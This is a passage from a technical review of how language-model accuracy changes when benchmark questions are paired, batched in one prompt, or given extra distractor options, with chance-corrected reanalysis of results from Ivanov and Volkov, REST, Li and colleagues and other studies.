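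The combined-option drops average 19%, compared with 23% expected from arithmetic. If these are joint scores, only GPT-4o mini did clearly worse than the product baseline, and the format did little or no harm to the others. If they are per-question scores, as described in the caption, every model lost at least a tenth of its accuracy, including two that had handled two-digit replies almost perfectly. Under joint scoring, Ministral 8B would be well above the product baseline for no obvious reason, while under per-question scoring, the drops would be close to that baseline only by coincidence. Per-question scoring is somewhat more likely because of the caption, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm it.

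### Harder questions lose more

If the two-digit scores are per-question, blind guessing still earns 25% on WMDP-bio and GPQA and 10% on MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o mini's 26% on paired GPQA questions is then only one point above chance, so its score could hardly have fallen further. Relative drops on GPQA look moderate for small models partly because those models scored barely above chance even on the unpaired questions.

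After chance correction, GPT-4o kept 88% of its original score on WMDP-bio, 78% on MMLU-Pro and only 51% on GPQA. So the raw drops are poor evidence for Ivanov and Volkov's explanation that scores fell more on MMLU-Pro because it has ten options per question instead of four. Scores can fall further on a ten-option test because its chance level is lower, and GPT-4o lost a larger share of its corrected score on GPQA, which has four options.

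The same correction gives a rough test of whether models do worse only because they fail to decode the format. If a model misread a fixed share of two-digit prompts and guessed on those, the share of its chance-corrected score that it kept would equal the share of prompts it read correctly. That share should be the same on WMDP-bio and GPQA, which both have four options, but Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 96% on WMDP-bio and 58% on GPQA. Of the eight models, all but Gemini 1.5 Flash kept less on GPQA.

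The GPQA figures are noisy. Even if the test used all 448 questions, the share kept by a large model would be uncertain by roughly 15 percentage points. But the direction is consistent, which suggests that pairing hurts more when the questions are hard. A model may have to work out part of a hard answer internally while reading, and a second question may interfere with that. Or it may retrieve weakly learned facts less reliably when it has two questions to answer. Harder questions may also be longer or more technical, which would make the paired prompt harder to decode. The experiment has no control that would separate these explanations.

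### Does the format confuse the models?

Ivanov and Volkov proposed two hypotheses. The first concerned the number of answer options and led to their experiment with city names. The second was that pairing questions confuses the models, in which case a different format or some training might reduce the loss in performance. They tested the second hypothesis in three ways.

Scores fell in both the two-digit and combined-option formats, and the paper concludes that models struggle with dual questions regardless of presentation. This doesn't follow, because both formats are unusual and a model could have trouble with each for a different reason. If both charts use per-question scores, the differences between the formats are at least as informative as the similarity. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 3% with two digits and 17% with combined options, while Gemini 1.5 Flash lost about 30% and 17%. The questions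 and the facts needed were the same, so difficulty in recalling two facts at once can't explain these shifts, and some of the loss must come from the format. If the combined-option scores are joint, the chart compares two different quantities and provides little evidence about either hypothesis.

The way models write numbers may cause some of the trouble. GPT-4 has a single token for every number of up to three digits, according to *Tokenization counts* (2024), while Mistral's 2023 models write each digit separately. If GPT-4o works like GPT-4, it has to choose both answers in one step when it replies "20". A model that writes one digit at a time can choose the first answer and then the second. This would fit Mistral Large's tiny loss on WMDP-bio, but not Ministral 8B's loss of around 30%. According to *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), Gemini models also group up to three digits,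 yet Gemini 1.5 Pro lost very little. Tokenization may contribute, but it isn't the main reason models differ. Putting a space between the digits would have been an easy way to check its effect.

The most informative test was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Ivanov and Volkov made pairs from WMDP's questions on chemical weapons, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to answer them in the two-digit format, and then tested both on the other benchmarks. The relative drops shrank in all six cases:

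| Model | WMDP-bio | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.6% → 23.7% | 22.7% → 15.0% | 64.3% → 39.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% → 5.3% | 21.3% → 12.7% | 17.7% → 11.1% |

Training removed between a quarter and two-fifths of each drop. A model can't learn much of the biology, law or physics in these benchmarks from questions about chemical weapons, so most of the gain must come from handling pairs better. Missing knowledge therefore didn't cause a substantial part of the original drop. Training also helped on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, although the printed training example has four.

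The remaining drop may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format rather than failed recall, because a single round of training on one subject may not teach the format completely. More varied pairs might have closed more of the gap. Practice with pairs could also make a model better at retrieving two facts in one step, so the gain can't be attributed to decoding alone.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with models trained on single chemistry questions, which would show whether any practice at answering directly helps. The paper doesn't give the fine-tuned models' scores on single questions either. If training changed those scores, the reported drops could shrink or grow for reasons unrelated to pairing.

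The last test used few-shot prompting, with four solved pairs placed in the prompt before the real one. It produced no statistically significant improvement for any model on any of the three benchmarks. This makes it less likely that the models simply misunderstood the instructions, for example by numbering the options from the wrong digit, because seeing four correct replies should have helped with that.

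The strength of this evidence depends on the benchmark, because the paper gives no scores for this test. On WMDP-bio, a gain of about 4 points would have been detectable, and GPT-4o mini had lost 23, so the examples didn't repair most of the damage. On GPQA, even with all 448 questions, a gain would have had to exceed about 6 points to be distinguishable from sampling error in a simple comparison of two scores. The entire drop there was only 4–9 points, so four examples could have undone most of it without producing a statistically significant gain.

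Fine-tuning helped where examples did not, so the models most likely mostly understood the prompt but followed it unreliably. They may have had trouble combining two chosen answers into one number, or choosing the right answers without space to reason first. The paper doesn't report a format-only control, which would have distinguished these problems, or separate scores for the two digits, which would have helped.

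It also gives no error bars in the pairing charts and doesn't state how many times each test was run, although the results for longer option lists average three runs. It doesn't explain how replies in the wrong format were scored, which could matter a good deal for a model as small as Ministral 8B.

### Later models

All eight models are now old, and none was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 to be less affected by the rewriting but left this to future work. Nobody appears to have published a replication of either pairing format on models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers have run several related experiments, but each changes something besides the models.

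*REST* (2025) comes closest in the number of questions, since it gave reasoning models one to five GPQA Diamond questions per prompt, including pairs. But the models answered the questions one by one and marked each answer separately instead of giving a two-digit reply. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) gave o1 and DeepSeek-R1 batches of 5, 10 or 15 questions. Both models reasoned less per question in batches on all 13 datasets. This makes the expected advantage of reasoning models less certain, because it depends partly on their taking the time to reason about each question.

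Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, tested newer models with at least three questions per prompt and let them reason. To rule out missing ability, they used only questions that each model had solved in all three separate attempts. Claude Opus 5 still lost about 7 percentage points when it got ten such GPQA Diamond questions at once. Performance did not drop on short factual questions with one-word or numeric answers. This counts against the idea that retrieving several facts together is difficult in itself, though models that can write out their reasoning can retrieve the facts one after another.

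The main experiment by Eltahir and colleagues is the closest to the combined-option format. They merged the options of several questions into one list and asked for one letter per question, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. With three MMLU-Pro questions and 30 options, per-question accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 88.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, their best model, but from 42.6% to 25.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller and older model. With five GPQA questions and 20 options, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 81.2%. The weaker model's larger drop on MMLU-Pro matches the 2024 results for three of the four companies.

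They also used questions about reading passages to test whether the format itself lowered scores. They kept the prompt and the length of the list but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question from another group. All eleven models then scored at least as high as they did on ordinary multiple choice. The new wrong options were easier to reject, which could have masked a small drop caused by the format, but probably not one as large as GPT-4o mini's in the two-digit format.

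## Several questions in one prompt, each scored separately

Several larger experiments score each question in a group separately, so a drop in score can't be explained by the arithmetic of requiring several correct answers at once. They also let the model write each answer separately instead of combining two answers into one number. Some models lose nothing, while others lose more than half their original score. The difference depends mostly on how hard the questions are and how much reasoning the model needs to write before answering.

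### Batches of short problems

In *Exploring the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs Handling Multiple Problems at once*, Wang, Kodner and Rambow (2024) gave seven models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4, batches of 3 to 100 short texts or pairs of texts to classify. The six benchmarks included deciding whether a text is positive or negative and whether a sentence is grammatical, and the models wrote one label per line. Average accuracy fell only about 3 points, from 75.5% on single texts to 72.3% in batches, even though the second average includes batches of 50 and 100.

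Batching didn't change the kinds of mistakes models made. The mix of wrong labels differed significantly between single texts and batches in 9 of 180 comparisons, or 5%, which is the rate expected from chance alone at the significance threshold used. Errors usually didn't cluster at the start or end of a batch.

Changing the form of the reply lowered accuracy much more. In one variant, the models saw the same batches but had to list the numbers of the texts that belonged under each label. Accuracy was 12.1 points lower than with one label per text when a single reply covered all the labels, and 32.0 points lower when a separate prompt asked about each label. The larger drop is partly due to the scoring. A model that listed a text as positive in one reply and as negative in another got no credit for it, so several replies had to be right together, as in a joint score. The 12.1-point drop is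 a better estimate of the effect of the new reply format. Listing numbers wasn't hard in itself, since the strongest models did it almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the labels.

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B on 12 benchmarks of arithmetic, common sense and symbol manipulation. When all the problems in a prompt came from one benchmark, the models did about as well as on single problems, and sometimes better, although accuracy usually declined as batches grew. When each problem came from a different benchmark, accuracy averaged about 10.5 points lower than on single problems over 540 comparisons. It was lower in 81.7% of the comparisons, by an average of 13.5 points, and higher in the rest, by an average of 2.9 points.

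This result is less informative about pairs than it seems. Each prompt contributes one comparison per problem, so 60% of the comparisons come from prompts with eight or ten problems.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models lack true understanding of the problems. But mixing benchmarks also mixed the answer formats. One problem might need a yes or no, the next a letter and the next a number. Switching formats within one reply, rather than a failure of reasoning, could account for some of the drop in performance, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Each of Ivanov and Volkov's pairs came from a single benchmark and used one answer format, so they are closer to the batches where performance dropped little.

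A smaller comparison suggests that models learn to handle batches separately from learning the task. On the grammar benchmark, the raw version of Llama-3 8B scored 78.5% on single sentences, and the version with instruction tuning (further training on following requests) scored 80.5%. With five sentences at a time, the raw version fell to 60.6%, but the tuned version fell only to 79.4%. Instruction tuning isn't always necessary, since the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 lost just 2 points. Still, a model can evidently lose 18 points because it is bad at answering in batches, which fits the earlier finding that practice on chemistry pairs improved scores on paired biology questions.

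### REST and the difference between hard and easy questions

*REST* added long written reasoning and very hard problems, which none of these 2024 tests used. It tested 34 models, most of them reasoning models, on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. Each prompt contained several consecutive questions from one benchmark. The next prompt started one question later, wrapping around at the end of the benchmark. With three questions per prompt, every question therefore appeared three times, once in each position. This prevents an easy question from always benefiting from coming first, though each question keeps the same neighbours. The score is the share of individual answers that are right.

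The main results average over four group sizes, which were two to five questions for the harder benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81.7% with questions asked alone to 52.5% in groups. On GPQA Diamond, it fell only from 70.2% to 64.6%, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 76.3% to 73.1%. On grade-school word problems, R1 scored 96.2% both alone and in groups of up to 12.

Averages over group sizes hide what happens with just two questions, which is the comparison that matters most for paired-question encodings. This table shows accuracy with one, two and five questions per prompt:

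| Model | GPQA Diamond: 1 → 2 → 5 | AIME24: 1 → 2 → 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.2 → 70.5 → 60.7 | 81.7 → 66.7 → 31.3 |
| o4-mini | 76.3 → 74.2 → 72.8 | 73.3 → 62.5 → 42.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 78.8 → 72.7 → 63.7 | 76.7 → 65.8 → 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 60.1 → 57.8 → 50.7 | 72.9 → 63.3 → 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 51.0 → 38.4 → 27.2 | 54.2 → 35.0 → 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.9 → 33.1 → 34.9 | 10.0 → 7.7 → 8.4 |

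With two GPQA Diamond questions in one prompt, DeepSeek-R1 lost nothing, and o4-mini and the 32-billion-parameter model lost about 2 points each. The sampling error of a single score on 198 questions is about 3 points, so chance could explain these two losses, but almost certainly not the 7-billion-parameter model's 13-point loss. On AIME24, adding a second problem lowered the scores of all five reasoning models in the table by at least 9 points.

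The model in the last row doesn't write long reasoning. Long reasoning gave the small DeepSeek-R1-7B a 15-point advantage over this model on single GPQA Diamond questions, but DeepSeek-R1-7B scored lower when each prompt contained five questions.

Grouping problems also separated models with similar scores on easier benchmarks. On MATH500, DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 93.0% on single problems and its 32-billion-parameter relative scored 94.6%, but in groups they scored 66.8% and 89.0%. Grouping sometimes reversed two models' ranking. AReaL-boba-RL-7B, a further-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter model, scored 2 points higher than the original on single problems but 6 points lower in groups.

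### What went wrong in the groups

*REST* sorts four models' AIME24 errors into six types. DeepSeek-R1's were mostly omitted questions and reasoning errors. The paper attributes 42% of the "performance degradation" to these two types. This number makes more sense as a share of all answers, because R1 got 47.5% wrong overall and the other error types were rare. Light-R1-7B, a small model, more often repeated a phrase endlessly or had its output cut off at the length limit.

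An omitted question gives no evidence about whether the model could have solved it. If R1 did as well on the first of two AIME24 problems as it does on single ones, its overall score of 66.7% means it solved only about 52% of the second problems. Accuracy tended to fall with position, probably in large part because models omitted questions.

None of the four models broke the required answer format on AIME24. *REST* takes this as evidence that the losses come from the models, not the test. That is mostly fair, but the marking script missed some correct answers. When another language model extracted the answers, DeepSeek-R1-7B's score on grouped questions rose from 66.8% to 70.6% on MATH500 and from 36.1% to 41.1% on AMC23, a set of easier competition problems. So about 4 of the 26 points the model lost on MATH500 may be due to marking errors.

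Models also did better when the easy problems came first. *REST* attributes this to long reasoning on the first question, which in weaker models such as DeepSeek-R1-7B used up tokens and filled the context with material irrelevant to the next question. Models that did well on grouped questions, including DeepSeek-R1 itself, shortened their reasoning on the first question when others followed.

Models trained to reason briefly lost less accuracy when prompts contained several problems, which supports this explanation. One such version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 88.2% on single MATH500 problems, below the original's 93.0%. With nine problems per prompt, it scored 66.0%, while the original scored 49.4%.

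Running out of space is a weaker explanation. Raising the token limit from 32,000 to 128,000 changed the scores of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models by less than 1 point on every maths benchmark. More room doesn't help a model that repeats itself endlessly or one that stops after the first answer. Long reasoning on one question may therefore hurt performance by making the model lose track of the task.

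*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) found similar behaviour in reasoning models that took whole exams under a shared token budget. They mostly worked through the questions in the order given, used fewer tokens on later ones, and barely adjusted for how many points each question was worth. When told to plan first, they spread their effort over more questions but did not direct it to those worth more points.

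### Less reasoning for each question

Li and colleagues show that grouping questions can lower accuracy even when a model omits nothing and has plenty of space. They tested Claude Opus 5 and seven open models on groups of 3, 6, 10 and 20 questions. To count the reasoning tokens spent on each question, they labelled every question and told the models to name the label whenever they turned to that question.

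Models wrote less per question as groups grew. The share of its usual reasoning that a question received was roughly

share = k^m

where k is the number of questions and m is a negative number that varies by model and dataset. The median m was −0.54. At that value, a question in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. The smallest group had three questions, but the same formula would give 69% for a pair. Qwen3.8 27B, the newest of the open models, cut back much less. Its median m was −0.15, which means 71% in a group of ten and 90% in a pair.

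Models' reasoning shrank by about the same share on easy and hard questions. They still correctly answered questions that normally take brief reasoning, but often missed questions that need long reasoning. The table shows accuracy when questions were asked singly and in groups of six. OneWordQA asks for simple facts such as capitals and atomic numbers, StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that combine a few everyday facts, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

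| Benchmark | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3.8 27B | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OneWordQA | 92.4 → 92.8 | 93.3 → 93.4 | 72.0 → 76.5 |
| StrategyQA | 70.0 → 73.2 | 79.4 → 80.2 | 56.9 → 58.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | 89.0 → 85.8 | 92.4 → 91.9 | 70.1 → 60.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.5 → 51.8 | 83.2 → 79.2 | 49.1 → 23.6 |

One model was an exception on OneWordQA. A version of Qwen3 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 81.5% to 28.6%, which Li and colleagues traced to replies that didn't follow the required answer format. The model could obviously still recall the capitals, but someone who saw only the two scores might have concluded that it recalls much less when asked several questions at once.

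To check whether shorter reasoning alone can lower accuracy, Li and colleagues gave models one question at a time and cut off the reasoning at about the length it had in the group. Accuracy fell again, most of all on questions that normally take long reasoning. The drops were larger than in groups, as expected, because cutting reasoning off partway hurts accuracy more than keeping it brief from the start. The test shows that less reasoning is enough to cause losses of this size, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

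Each model mostly failed the same questions whatever the size, order and membership of the group (the correlation between group sizes, corrected for measurement noise, was 0.81). Different models overlapped much less in which questions they failed (the correlation was 0.24). The consistency within each model also makes it less likely that the content of particular neighbours caused the failures, because changing the neighbours should then have changed the results more often.

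Claude Opus 5 scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond when each prompt contained one question and 88.7% when it contained six. Its larger loss, about 7 points, came with ten questions per prompt, but that test used only questions the model had reliably solved alone, so its score had almost no room to rise. On the full benchmark, a model can also get questions right in a group that it gets wrong alone, and these gains offset some of the losses. The full benchmark therefore gives a better estimate of how much a score will change, while the restricted test is better for detecting harm to individual answers.

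Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, found that models reasoned less per question in batches without losing accuracy. OpenAI's o1 scored 79% on single GPQA questions and 83%, 81% and 82% in batches of 5, 10 and 15, while its reasoning fell from about 7,600 tokens per question to 1,300. They argue that the models overthink single questions. The gains could be chance, because each benchmark contributed only 100 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points. The single-question score may also be too low, because models sometimes used up their token budget on single questions without giving an answer, which counted as a mistake. DeepSeek-R1's scores rose too, but some columns in its table seem to be misaligned, so the o1 results are safer to use.

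Shorter reasoning can help when a model would otherwise second-guess a correct answer, and hurt when the problem takes many steps. Li and colleagues saw both effects. The weaker models improved on simple factual and everyday questions, but performance fell on nearly every AIME problem with as few as three in a prompt.

### Questions that help and questions that interfere

Average accuracy can also stay about the same while many individual answers change. In *Read Together, Answer Apart*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models answered up to 16 short questions about each of 100 photographs, first one at a time and then all together, with extended reasoning turned off. When answering the questions together, each model corrected between 15.4% and 29.8% of the answers it had got wrong separately. But models also got wrong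 some of the answers they had previously got right, from 4.7% for the strongest model to 30.8% for the weakest. The net change in accuracy ranged from −12.0 to +6.3 percentage points.

Suppose a model scores 70% when each question is asked alone. When the questions share a prompt, it corrects 20% of its errors but gets 8% of its previously correct answers wrong. It gains 6 points and loses 5.6, so its score rises by only 0.4 points even though 11.6% of its answers have switched between right and wrong.

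Only some of the corrections were due to useful information in the earlier questions. Guo and colleagues also placed other material of the same length before the target question. From the second position onwards, models corrected 22.3% of their errors after questions about the same photograph, 15.7% after unrelated text questions and 13.7% after questions about a different image. So about two-thirds of the corrections would have happened with irrelevant questions in front. Many answers were probably so uncertain that almost any change in the prompt could alter them. The other corrections do seem to depend on what the earlier questions contributed, since later answers became less accurate in all 14 models that allowed this test when the earlier questions could not draw on the image.

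A language model reads a prompt from left to right, so later questions can't affect how it reads the first one, but they can affect its answer, which it writes after reading the whole prompt. In the same 14 models, grouping made 127 of 1,384 first-question answers wrong. When Guo and colleagues hid the other questions only while the model wrote that answer, the number fell to 61. Roughly half of these errors therefore came from having the other questions in view when the model answered. Hiding the other questions for every answer raised overall accuracy on the photographs for 12 of the 14 models, by up to 4.7 points.

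This is the best evidence for interference that has little to do with how long a model reasons. It could apply to two-digit replies, where the model also answers one question while another is in the prompt. But the test used images and open-weight models with at most 35 billion parameters, and the harm was much smaller in strong models. The questions in a benchmark pair also don't share a photograph, so asking them together is likely to help less and could still hurt performance.

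Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a second task more directly. Five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered one target problem while remembering three words, counting keywords or doing arithmetic. Only the target answer counted towards the score. On maths word problems, remembering words made no difference, but arithmetic lowered scores by 3.2 points and counting lowered them by 6.1. Scores fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points on chains of linked facts and by 4.2 to 6.5 on analogies.

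Adding problems that the model could ignore only slightly reduced accuracy on maths and fact chains. It reduced accuracy more on analogies, where the extra problems resembled the target but followed a different rule, so each one suggested a competing answer. Layout mattered far more than the presence of other problems. When Gupta and colleagues shuffled the sentences of different maths problems together, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt contained the same information.

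Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, found small losses with roughly 20–100 items in a prompt and a collapse beyond that. The number of items mattered more than the length of the text. Their tasks call for an overall answer, such as the general sentiment of many film reviews, so errors on individual items can add up, and the losses aren't purely a per-question effect. A prompt with two questions is also far below that range.

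### Is having two questions the problem?

Ivanov and Volkov's conclusion that models struggle with dual questions however they are presented is too general. DeepSeek-R1 answered two GPQA Diamond questions together as accurately as one, and most models could recall simple facts in groups of 20 without losing accuracy. In these cases, the model could write each answer separately, with no limit on length.

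The claim holds better for problems that need long reasoning. Adding a second AIME24 problem lowered strong reasoning models' scores by around 10 to 15 points, and small reasoning models also lost a good deal on pairs of GPQA Diamond questions. But these losses come largely from models skipping questions and shortening their reasoning. Neither can explain a fall on WMDP-bio when the model has to answer immediately in two digits, because it writes no reasoning and a two-digit reply leaves no room to omit an answer. The larger experiments therefore support the claim mainly in cases where the fall has a different cause than it would on WMDP-bio.

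Written reasoning lets a model work through factual questions one at a time, but its accuracy on hard questions then depends on how it divides its effort. Models did well without written reasoning in the 2024 classification batches, where they wrote one label per line. Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only about 1 point on groups of three MMLU-Pro questions with little or no reasoning. The lack of reasoning therefore probably doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o mini's WMDP-bio score fell by nearly a third.

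The reply format is the most likely remaining explanation for the loss. In the classification tests, it lowered performance about four times as much as batching did, and models trained to follow instructions handled batches better than base models. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differ and classifying short texts is easier than answering virology questions. A direct test would give the same models the same WMDP-bio pairs, still without reasoning, but ask for the two answers on separate lines. If most of the loss disappeared, the two-digit number would be the cause; if it remained, unreliable recall would become a much better explanation.

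## Adding wrong answers to the list

An expanded-option encoding keeps each question in its own prompt, so a lower score can't come from requiring two right answers at once or from dividing effort between questions. Ivanov and Volkov added city names as wrong answers to WMDP-bio questions and shuffled the options. They tested lists of several lengths and averaged three runs for each length. In their printed example, the question is which body cavity contains the pituitary gland, and the options include Kyoto, Sydney, Shenzhen, Minsk and Lagos among the anatomical answers.

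Scores still fell, by 9–13% in relative terms when the list grew from 4 to 10 options and by 11–17% when it grew to 26. For scores of 80–90%, the know-or-guess model predicts relative drops of only 2–5% at 10 options and 3–7% at 26, and no drop if the language model rules out the cities. For a language model that starts at 85%, guessing doesn't explain about 5 to 8 percentage points of the loss at 10 options.

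Guessing also doesn't explain the pattern of the losses. All the models lost similar shares of their scores, but if the losses came from fewer lucky guesses, weak models should lose a much larger share. A model that scores 61% with four options, as Ministral 8B did, should lose 13% of its score with ten options, while a model that scores 85% should lose 3.5%.

Most of the drop came with the first six added cities, and the next sixteen added little. It doesn't look as if each city has the same small chance of fooling the model, since a drop of 9–13% at ten options would then grow to 29–40% at 26. The model seems to do worse once the list is no longer an ordinary four-option list, almost regardless of how long it gets.

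### What could cause the unexplained loss

Shuffling is the most mundane possible explanation, but it could matter a lot. Ivanov and Volkov don't state whether they also shuffled the four-option baseline. If they left it in its published order, their comparison changes both the order and the number of options. Shuffling alone would then lower the score of a model that had memorised the published items, or of one whose preferred answer positions happened to match the published order. This drop would appear once and stay about the same however many cities were added. Shuffling also breaks any item with an option such as "both 1 and 3". A shuffled four-option version would have been an easy control.

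Position preferences could also explain an extra loss, but only if they have more influence in longer lists, since a four-option list has first and last positions too. Ivanov and Volkov note that GPT-4o mini favours the first options in a list and avoids the last ones.

The model might also choose the wrong label for its answer, settling on "Cranial" but writing 7 instead of 8. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) measured how far labels and positions can determine an answer when knowledge can't help. It used 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four random answers, one of them arbitrarily marked as right, so a model that ignores the format should score 25%. The prompt also contained five solved examples, and in the main test the right answer was in the same position in the examples as in the question. All 13 open models averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%.

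When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, several models fell to near chance on the nonsense questions. On real benchmarks, the same change reduced the variance between answer orders to about a third and lowered accuracy only slightly. Much of the score on nonsense questions came from copying the pattern in the solved examples. The printed city-name prompt has no solved examples, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to WMDP-bio. But the experiment does show that labels and positions can decide an answer when a model has no better basis for choosing.

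The cities might also interfere with the comparison of the four real candidates, even if the model never picks a city. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *DCR*, found some evidence for this. They asked GPT-3.5 each question four or five times, deleted every option it had never chosen, and asked again. On questions where the model had given its most common answer in 40–60% of attempts, accuracy rose from 45% to 56%. If the model had kept choosing among the remaining options as before, deleting the others would have made no difference.

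However, accuracy fell from 65% to 62% on questions where the most common answer had appeared in 60–80% of attempts. The second prompt also included an instruction to "delve deeper" into the remaining choices, so some of the gain may come from that instruction rather than the shorter list.

Counting which wrong options the models picked would help separate these explanations. If a model writes a wrong label at random, about two-thirds of those errors should be cities, because six of the nine wrong options are cities. If the cities only interfere with the comparison, the new errors should be biology terms. Ivanov and Volkov don't report this count.

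Recent models may not have the problem. Eltahir and colleagues tested long lists of unrelated answers, which didn't lower any model's score. But those lists contained none of the item's original distractors, while the city lists kept all three. Repeating the city-name test on a current model would be an easy way to find out.

### Two to ten plausible options

When the distractors are plausible, fewer lucky guesses explain a surprisingly large part of the drop in accuracy. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, took 9,417 ten-option items from MMLU-Pro and randomly removed distractors to make versions with two, four, six and eight options. They trained two small models on one version at a time, with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, then tested them on all five versions of 1,413 items held back from training.

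Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ten options, scored 77.0% with two options and 58.6% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses are enough to account for the difference, because the chance-corrected accuracy is 0.54 in both cases, calculated as (0.770 − 0.5)/0.5 with two options and (0.586 − 0.1)/0.9 with ten.

This agreement is partly luck, as the other chance-corrected scores show:

| Model and training | 2 options | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
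| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on ten options | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on two options | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on ten options | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2-7B, trained on two options | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

After training on questions with two options, both models get steadily worse as the list grows. After training on ten, Qwen2-7B does worse with two options than with ten, which is hard to explain if adding wrong answers simply makes questions harder. The list length used in training evidently affects how well a model does at other lengths.

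The models trained on two options did better on two-option tests than the models trained on ten, which suggests that two-option training doesn't simply teach less, even though half of all random guesses earn a reward. Guo, Ge and colleagues also had each model write eight new distractors for its two-option training items. On the ten-option test, this closed about 60% of the gap for Llama and all of it for Qwen. The new distractors contained no expert knowledge that the model lacked, so much of the benefit probably came from practising with ten options.

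After training on two options, both models also picked A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the right answers were spread evenly over A to J. Training on ten options nearly removed this preference, and the original models were in between. A model that has seen mostly four-option exam questions may therefore underuse the later labels in a long list. This could explain part of the loss with city names and why it was similar across models.

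Qwen2.5-14B's results are more relevant to ordinary benchmark use, because Guo, Ge and colleagues tested it without any of this training. Its accuracy fell from 81.9% with two options to 62.6% with ten. If it knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, its accuracy with ten options would have been 67.4%. Guessing therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the fall, and partial knowledge could explain some of the remaining 5 points.

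A larger model also judged 400 replies to measure how often a right answer followed from bad reasoning, and people verified its judgments. Right answers with flawed reasoning made up 24.1% of replies with two options and 9.5% with ten. A model that knows 54% of the answers and guesses the rest would get about 23% right by luck with two options and 5% with ten. The two-option result is close to this prediction, and the ten-option result is higher, as one would expect if the model can eliminate some options before it guesses. Plausible distractors remove undeserved credit, which is a good reason to include more than two or three.

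### Are newer models harder to distract?

In *Instruction Boundary*, Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) concluded that extra options don't easily mislead recent models. On 300 MMLU-Pro items, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 84.0% to 71.3% as the number of choices rose from one to nine. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1 to 3 points each.

The paper is unclear about whether this number includes the right answer. It probably doesn't, because otherwise GPT-3.5 would have failed 16% of questions that had only one option. If the number excludes the right answer, the lists ran from two to ten options, and GPT-3.5's chance-corrected accuracy was 0.68 at both lengths. So there is little reason to think that GPT-3.5 was easier to distract. It knew fewer answers and therefore guessed more often, and a guess is less likely to be right on a longer list.

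The newer models' scores are also suspiciously high. Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.3% with nine options in this test, but only 58.6% with ten options in the experiment by Guo, Ge and colleagues, even after training on MMLU-Pro questions. The 300 questions may have been unusually easy, or something in the prompt may have revealed the answers. Either way, scores this close to 100% are weak evidence that added distractors don't lower accuracy on difficult questions.

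In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on medical questions. They had 17 models choose between the right answer and one to four of the item's own distractors, picked at random, without written reasoning. On MedQA, which uses US medical licensing exam questions, average accuracy fell from 76.6% with two options to 57.4% with five. *CLEAR* treats this as a growing failure to separate signal from noise. But the smallest Gemma model fell from 51.9% to 24.7%, close to the chance levels of 50% and 20%. It lost more points than GPT-5.2 because it lacked the knowledge to answer the questions.

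After chance correction, the average fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. GPT-5.2's score fell from 95.5% to 90.5%, or from 0.91 to 0.88 after correction. The small drop after correction could be sampling error, because GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each dataset.

*CLEAR* also reports that larger models resist distractors better, but guessing can explain the difference between two Qwen2.5 models on MedQA. When the number of options rose from two to three, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14 points and Qwen2.5-72B lost only 7. Guessing alone would produce losses of 11 and 4 points, because the larger model guesses less often. Both models lost about 3 points more than that, so the larger model did no better on the part of the loss that guessing can't explain. Written reasoning didn't reduce the loss per distractor either.

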